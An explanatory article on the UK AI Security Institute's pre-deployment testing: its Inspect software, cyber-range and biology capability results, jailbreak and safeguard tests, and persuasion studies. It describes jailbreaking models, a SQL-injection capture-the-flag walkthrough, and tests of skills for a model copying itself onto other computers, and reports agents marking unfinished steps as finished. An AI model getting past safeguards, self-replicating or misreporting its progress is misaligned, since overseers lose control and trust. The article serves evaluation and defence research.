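# The UK AI Security Institute's Published Research and Pre-Deployment Tests

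## The institute, its access to models and the Inspect testing software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and publishes some of its findings. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary Michelle Donelan launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It took its present name on 14 February 2025. The institute focuses on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable systems, and on abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also studies safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and AI's effects on its users.

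The AI Security Institute grew quickly. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff and £66m a year in funding. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in a December 2026 speech that the annual figure was £80m. The two figures may refer to different years.

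The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's work among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In October the institute still described itself online as part of its original department.

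The reorganisation gave the institute no legal powers. It cannot demand a model from a company, and it cannot block or delay a release. In November 2026 a committee of MPs counted the missing powers over model access and deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, want a regulator that can compel access, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing.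 Business Quarter reported that he worried Britain could lose access to models built abroad if it made such a rule alone.

### How the institute gets models

The institute's access to models depends on developers' agreement. At the Bletchley summit, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Early in 2024, the British finance minister announced that the institute had carried out a pre-deployment test, an evaluation of a model that its developer has shared before public release.

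The institute's access to models is voluntary, so it can lapse without anyone breaking a law, and in September 2026 it partly did. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cited Politico and Bloomberg. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without giving it to the institute. The US administration then dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, in *Britain steps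 up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The institute therefore had access again by late 2026, still on a voluntary basis.

The institute lacks the capacity to test every model, as the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained three months after its launch. It chooses models by roughly estimating how likely they are to have harmful capabilities, based partly on how much computing power the developer used for training and how widely people will be able to use the model.

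Time also limits testing. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, which the institute called a pilot and an ideal rather than settled practice. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, including trying new ways to attack the safeguards. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of probing by domain experts, and perhaps an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. A developer about to launch may not allow that much time. To save time, the institute designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before the model arrives. It has also considered running most of its tests on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one due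 for release, though how similar the proxy must be remains an open question.

The institute asks for much more access than customers will get. It wants the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to train the model further on particular tasks. It asks for this because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that declines to explain an attack may still have the knowledge to carry it out, and someone may later find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block.

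Developers need not grant all these requests. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute's *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) describes one case, the testing of OpenAI's o1 model. The two institutes had a limited time to test an early version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for release. It also had problems with tool use and output formatting, which the testers had to work around. The released model therefore differed somewhat from the one tested, and was probably harder to misuse and possibly more capable.

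### What it publishes

Developers see the findings before the public, which later sees only some of them. In the o1 test, the two institutes gave OpenAI their initial results before the release, when the company could still act on them. The AI Safety Institute promised to publish only "a select portion" of its results, and held back anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. Some results appear without the models' names, as the first set did in May 2024. Even within the institute, staff use one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment exercise.

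The institute also keeps details of its methods confidential, because a developer who knew the test could manipulate the result, most obviously by training a model on the questions. This is a decent reason, but it limits what outsiders can check. Of the 47 cybersecurity tasks that the UK institute used on o1, 15 came from public sources and 32 were privately developed. Outsiders cannot rerun those 32 and have to trust the institute's account of how hard they are.

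No published result certifies a model as safe. The AI Safety Institute said from the start that this was not its goal, that its evaluations were not comprehensive, and that developers were responsible for release decisions. It called itself "a secondary check". The renamed AI Security Institute later explained that the science is too young to support confident assurances. A test can show that a model did something dangerous under stated conditions. If the model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out in the days they had.

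### Inspect, step by step

The institute builds its tests in Inspect, its own open-source software for writing, running and scoring evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that attempts them and a scorer that grades the results. If the model has to take actions as well as give answers, the evaluation also has a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains those actions.

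The parts are easy to see in a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise that the player solves by finding a hidden string of text, the "flag". Suppose a small website has a faulty login page and the flag is in the administrator's account.

The dataset's single entry for this task contains the model's instructions (the site's address and the goal of finding the flag) and, separately, the exact text of the flag, which the model does not see. Other entries contain other puzzles in the same form.

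For a simple quiz question, the solver might send the text to the model once and collect the answer. The login page needs an agent, a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. The software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and loop is called a scaffold. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute describe the loop they used for o1:

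1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model replies with text that includes its next action.
3. The scaffold turns the reply into a command and runs it, then adds the output to the record and goes back to the first step.

On the invented website, the agent's first command might fetch the login page. Its second might enter a quotation mark as the username and produce an error message suggesting that the site inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query. A few steps later, the agent might enter a username that changes the query, get into the administrator's account and read the flag. It would then submit the flag using a special tool.

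All of those commands run inside the sandbox, which for o1 was a Docker container, a packaged Linux environment isolated from the rest of the host computer. The website under attack should also be in the test environment, so the agent doesn't need to touch a real one. A fresh container gives each attempt the same starting point. In its own cybersecurity tests of o1, the US institute installed standard security tools in the containers, stopped any command after 180 seconds, and limited each attempt to 100 messages.

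The scorer runs last and compares the submitted string with the stored flag. A match counts as a success and anything else as a failure. Evaluators like this format because it needs no human judgement. It is also crude, because an agent that found the faulty login but ran out of messages one step short gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing useful. The AI Security Institute suggests partial points or intermediate milestones, since a good test should show how close a model is to succeeding. Reading the transcripts also helps. For o1, the US institute had security specialists do this, some of them from the National Security Agency.

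Many questions have no flag to check for. A question about how to rescue a failing laboratory procedure, for example, may have several good answers, each of which could be worded in many ways. For these questions the institute uses automated grading, in which a second language model marks the answer against a rubric. Domain experts list in the rubric what a correct answer must contain, and staff calibrate the grader against human experts' marks. The grader can still make mistakes or be biased, and the institute advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

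A score depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a clumsy scaffold can make a capable model look weak. For o1, the testers first ran a separate "development set" of tasks and used the results to adjust the prompts and error recovery before the full evaluation. The separate set matters because tuning a scaffold on the tasks used for scoring would inflate the score.

The institute released Inspect as open source in May 2024. Hogarth argued in the progress report that safety testing needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that shared software is one way to get it. Later extensions include Inspect Cyber, which gives evaluators a standard way to describe a security task in configuration files and to run a known solution first to confirm that the task can be solved.

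Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect. The best-documented case is the US AI Safety Institute, the UK institute's partner in the o1 test. It adapted Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Stanford researchers had drawn from four professional-level competitions. The US institute modified Cybench to use agents based on Inspect and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. Common software makes it easier to share tests and check another team's work, but it doesn't by itself make scores comparable, since teams can still choose different prompts, tools and message limits.

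### Two measures for reading the results

Models answer with some randomness, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@N, which appears throughout the institute's cybersecurity results, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt.

The two can be far apart. Take a task on which a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.8, and it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.11. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

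1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The same model can therefore truthfully be reported as scoring 20% or 89% on the same task, and which figure is more informative depends on the use. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute used Pass@N where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked. An intruder trying to break into a computer system, for example, can usually tell and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Someone following wrong laboratory advice may not find out for weeks that it was wrong, so the single-try rate is more informative in that case.

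The same formula cannot convert a Pass@1 averaged across a set of tasks into a Pass@10. A model that averages 20% on single tries at ten tasks might have a 20% chance on every task, which gives an expected Pass@10 of 89%. It might also always solve two of the tasks and never solve the other eight, which gives a Pass@10 of 20%. Real task sets fall somewhere in between, so a reader needs both the average Pass@1 and the Pass@10.

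The standard error describes how far a score might move if the evaluators had picked different tasks of the same kind. It equals the standard deviation of the task scores (how widely they spread around their average) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The o1 report subtracts one from the number of tasks before taking the square root, which hardly changes the result for sets of this size.

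Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, each scored one or zero. The standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing it by the square root of 40, about 6.3, gives a standard error of about 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A conventional 95% margin is roughly twice that on each side, so the score of 50% is compatible with anything from about 34% to 66%. With only ten tasks, the standard error would be 16 points. Evaluators need four times as many tasks to halve the standard error, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, and good tasks are slow to write. Results split by difficulty level are even less certain, since each level contains only part of the set.

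This matters most when a new model seems to beat an old one. If each score has a standard error of 8 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 11 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be due to chance. The comparison is often more precise when both models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The error bars in the o1 report extend one standard error each way, about half the width of a 95% margin. The two institutes acknowledge that the bars also leave out any change in the results that a different agent design would have caused.

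## Tests of what models can do

### Five unnamed models in May 2024

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five language models already available to the public, which it identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Besides checking their safeguards, it measured what they could do in security, in chemistry and biology, and as agents.

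The security test consisted of capture-the-flag tasks. The institute took 83 from a public competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and had experts write 10 private ones. Each model got three tries at a task and passed if any of them succeeded. The strongest models solved more than half of the school tasks. On the university tasks, they sometimes worked out what an unfamiliar program file did but made no other progress. The institute included the private tasks because a model may have seen solutions to the public ones in its training data. The models did about as well on the private tasks, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the scores, though 10 tasks are too few to be sure.

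Experts wrote over 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Some were like a novice's questions and others like a specialist's, and the models answered in free text. The institute also gave the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one. Most of the models matched this expert baseline. Yellow gave more incomplete answers than the experts, and Green was slightly weaker overall. Parts of the baseline relied on few people, with only two experts answering each basic biology question.

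The automated grader had trouble with answers that were partly right. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.8 between human graders but only 0.52 between the automated grader and the humans. The automated grader rarely gave full marks to an answer that humans called incorrect (less than 1% of the time), but it could still have given full marks to partly right answers or marked correct ones down. The finding that Yellow's answers were more often incomplete depends on identifying partly right answers, which the grader did worst. The institute said it had since improved the grader.

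The models were much weaker as agents. The institute sorted tasks by how long a skilled software engineer would need. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take under an hour, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, but none of the long tasks, which would take over four hours and up to 20. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. The models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors, on short tasks. On long tasks, they planned well at first but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, and sometimes recorded unfinished steps as finished.

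### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Later in 2024 the institute and its US counterpart tested two models before release and published the results under the models' names. The earlier of the two was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. For the UK security test, specialists rated 47 tasks by the skill each would demand of a person. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit, for example, a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years in the field. These are the Pass@10 results that the US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute reported:

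| Model | 29 non-expert tasks | 14 apprentice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 82% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 0% |

In the apprentice column, the new Sonnet solved five of the 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%), a difference of one task. Each score has a standard error of 12 or 13 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of about 18 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, which can reduce that error. But even if the new model solved everything that the old one did plus one more, the standard error would be about 7 points, as large as the difference itself. The lead over GPT-4o is much firmer. All the models failed the three tasks rated above apprentice level.

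Staff also tried helping the new Sonnet with three tasks it had failed. On one, it reliably found two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not exploit the one at the core of the task, even with hints. On another, it could not write a working attack even after staff supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code. On the third, a networking task, it drew up a correct plan but failed to carry it out. So the model struggled mostly with execution, which its pass-or-fail score could not show.

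The UK institute also tested Sonnet on 14 software, AI-development and general reasoning tasks. Sonnet scored 66% on software, against 64% for the best comparison model, and 47% on reasoning, against 35%. With so few tasks, the software scores are effectively tied, and even the reasoning gap is uncertain. The institute tested Sonnet's abilities in biology too but withheld the results, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave no reason.

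The US institute did publish its biology results, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions. Sonnet scored well below human experts in three of five areas, about level with them at reading data tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. On Cybench, a public set of 40 security tasks, Sonnet solved 32.5% when allowed ten attempts at each task, one task fewer than the best comparison model. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

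OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute reported that it scored 79% on the UK security tasks at non-expert level, below the best comparison model's 90%, and tied with the best at 46% on apprentice tasks. It led on Cybench's professional-level tasks, with 45% against 35%. The early version's faults in tool use may partly explain why it trailed on easy tasks but led on harder ones, because an agent that garbles a command can fail a task it could otherwise solve.

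Sonnet was among the comparison models for o1, so its scores should be the same in both reports. The best comparison score at non-expert level was again 90%, but at apprentice level it was 46%, compared with Sonnet's 36% in the earlier report. The headline findings on o1 don't include the name of the model that scored 46%, so either Sonnet did better on a rerun or another model scored higher. The set of tasks may also have changed slightly, since 46% matches six tasks out of 13 but no whole number out of 14.

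The US figures changed too, so scores from different reports are evidently not interchangeable, even for the same model. The best single-try success rate on Cybench among the four models in the Sonnet report was 26.5%. When the US institute used the same four as comparisons for o1, the best rate was 30%, so at least one unchanged model had gained over three points. Changes to the scaffold, fixes to the tasks or, to some extent, luck could explain the gain, but the published headline findings do not show which did.

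### Trends across more than 30 systems

By late 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading systems, enough to look for trends across model generations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, again without naming them.

The best-known result is that models can complete increasingly long security tasks. The institute used a method from METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person and evaluators then find the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute treated eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter. The task lengths are estimates because nobody timed people on every task.

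Other abilities improved just as quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% to an average of 50%. In 2025 a model solved an expert-level security task for the first time.

The institute also tests for skills that a model would need in order to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of copying themselves over and keeping the copy running. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without being detected,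 so its success rate would be far lower than on the separate tasks. At the time, the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

In biology, the models went well past the baseline they had matched in 2024. On newer question sets, human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models beat them by up to 60% in relative terms, which in biology means a score of about 61%. Their lead was larger in diagnosing failed experiments, where they scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In late 2024, models first wrote laboratory procedures that graders judged feasible, and the institute confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

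The charts behind these trends plot the best model so far, so their lines can never fall, and they show little about what a typical model could do.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of security tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to reach a 25% success rate.

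Test scores also depend, increasingly, on how long a model is allowed to run. For Sonnet in 2024, halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its single-try score on Cybench by less than one point, presumably because it was already stuck after 50. Newer models can make good use of far longer runs. The institute said that it does not always build a custom scaffold, does not give models the maximum amount of computing power, and often cannot train them further on the task. A determined attacker might do all three and get more out of the same model.

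Test conditions can also make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. Most of the tasks isolate one skill and have a known solution, and the model doesn't have to avoid triggering alarms or deal with interference from colleagues. Models that do well on separate tasks may still fail when they have to combine them. In one biology exercise, models could find the components for a common design task online but struggled to assemble them in the right order. Written answers also don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires, so the institute runs uplift studies as well.

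These errors bias scores in opposite directions, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to work out the net effect. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores if the tasks, scaffold and budget stay the same.

### Cyber ranges and the Zero Energy result

To make its tests less artificial than short security tasks, the institute mainly uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps. In the 2025 results for one nine-stage range, models had increasing success with the easiest of the first three stages but rarely passed the other two.

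In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it too, in two of ten attempts, as dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. GPT-5.5 also averaged 71.4% on short expert-level tasks. No model had solved a task at that level before 2025. In later runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

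By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had solved so much of the older suite of short tasks that it could no longer measure how good they were, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* noted. The completed ranges contained deliberate flaws and almost no defences, and AISI acknowledged that its evidence did not show how models would fare against defended company systems.

The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not deliberately include a way in. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must gain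 administrative control of the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 12 out of 12 solved runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

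Besides running existing tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the result's limitations, which are substantial. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to intrusions. The machines lacked recent security updates, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most company networks today. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

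The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services directly, when they should first have had to take over machines on the network's outer edge. The runs therefore do not show that the models could have broken through the outer layer, though their later steps were still difficult and nobody had planned a route for them.

Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave the true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). More importantly, all the runs were against the same network, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably beat that network, but much weaker evidence about how many real networks it could beat. But the institute thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all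 improve the results.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it or impose safeguards on it as OpenAI can with its closed models. It therefore matters how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short security tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the cyber ranges, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

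The longer estimate rests on less evidence, because the institute has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan, and the results do not show which. The institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far.

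The models that GLM-5.2 matched were released before the April 2026 jump. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI cautioned against that inference because it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would make a similarly large jump.

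## Tests of safeguards and studies of AI's effects on people

AISI tests safeguards by sending a model harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, and recording how often it complies.

### How the institute scores a safeguard test

The basic score is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. An automated grader usually marks each reply as compliant or not. Evaluators may give the model a single attempt at each request or, as with Pass@N, count a request as answered if at least one of several attempts succeeds.

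Measuring only compliance can overstate the danger of a jailbreak, because some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. So AISI also asks harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the jailbreak, and compares the accuracy of the answers. This check is indirect because AISI has no answer key for the harmful questions. If the jailbreak does not reduce accuracy on the harmless questions, the harmful answers may well be correct too.

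In its May 2024 tests, AISI tried attacks on the safeguards of four of the five unnamed models. Staff prepared one basic attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on others. Without an attack, most models usually refused harmful questions, although the model code-named Green answered up to 28% of those in the institute's private set. Under attack, every model answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Accuracy on harmless questions did not fall substantially.

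The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute reported similar results from their joint tests of a named model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK staff had used a publicly known technique to develop a jailbreak against the June 2024 version, and they tried it unchanged on the October version. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful questions, the October version complied with 77.8% of the questions on one attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. On a private set of requests for help with crimes, the rates were 71.8% and 85.3%. Accuracy on a set of hard, harmless science questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

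Repeated attempts did not get answers to every request in the private set. If every request had had a 71.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts would have gotten answers to 99.8% of them. The actual figure was 85.3%, so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others.

The June version had complied with 98.7% of the HarmBench questions on one attempt. Staff had tuned the attack on that older model, so the drop to 77.8% doesn't show that Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Two other known attacks gave conflicting results. One attack's success rate on a single attempt rose from 25.0% to 35.7%, while the other's success rate within 20 attempts fell from 53% to 19%.

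Agents were just as vulnerable. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require several tools, a simple attack raised Sonnet's compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%. A separate score for how well it carried out the tasks rose from 5.8% to 70.6%. The tools were simulated and the tasks simplified, so these figures are better evidence of the model's willingness to help than of the damage it could do.

To check the grader, UK staff read at least 80 randomly chosen replies that it had marked as compliant for each combination of model, question set and attack. They agreed with it more than 95% of the time in most cases, and more than 90% for the main attack on the new Sonnet. Grading mistakes matter more when the model gets five attempts, because one wrongly marked reply is enough to count a request as answered. For the five-attempt measure, staff therefore checked at least one compliant reply to every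 request counted as answered.

The US institute used a finer scale, with a grader rating each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. With no attack, 98% of replies got the lowest score, but under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. This is some evidence that the replies were useful as well as compliant, though this grader had no answer key either. The later joint report on o1 did not cover safeguards.

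### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

When basic attacks get models to answer nearly every harmful request, the compliance rate no longer distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones. The institute later measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it produces are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

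In its 2025 trends report, AISI compared the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak. By then, several companies had added safety training and extra monitoring of conversations, and were repairing known jailbreaks faster. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

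This measure is closer to what an attacker cares about, but the comparison involves only two systems, and the time must depend partly on the expert's experience and luck. The safeguards had become harder to break, but AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Protection also varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The same model could be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other topics, partly because developers build some monitors for one topic only. Models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models had the weakest protection, since users can easily remove their trained refusals.

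More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI's explanation is that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

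In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a poorer measure of how hard a system is to attack. An alternative measure is how much money the attack costs. The research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models in July 2026 and reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold by company and topic. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with the highest failure rates. These figures depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit, but they support the institute's finding that protection is uneven.

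Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by filtering their training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models. However, further training might undo the protection.

AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because they give governments and defenders time to prepare. If the most capable models are hard to misuse, that preparation can happen before the same abilities become cheap and widespread. How much time they have depends on how soon poorly defended models catch up, which in cybersecurity has recently taken months.

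### Biology help on paper and in the laboratory

A jailbroken answer is dangerous only if someone can use it, so AISI runs uplift studies to test whether people can. In one, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. According to AISI, those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

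Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, a 54% success rate, or 2.7 times as many successes. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as many.

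*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent laboratory trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

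The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Language models are good at writing documents such as protocols, but the laboratory tasks also required people to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For molecular cloning, one of the core tasks, the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors.

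The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate benefit, because only four people in the AI group and five in the other group finished. The risk ratio (the AI group's completion rate divided by the other group's) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, devised after seeing the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is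 roughly the pattern that would appear if AI helped a lot with planning and a little with lab work.

AISI's internal studies found stronger signs than Hong and colleagues' trial that models help with laboratory work. Novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more persistent people may both ask more questions and do better anyway. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between model use and success in cell culture. Their trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results don't show how much a late-2026 model would help.

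### Persuasion

The institute's largest published experiments with people concern political persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between people whom a model tried to persuade and a control group.

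Hackenburg and colleagues found an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added only 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5. Telling models to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive.

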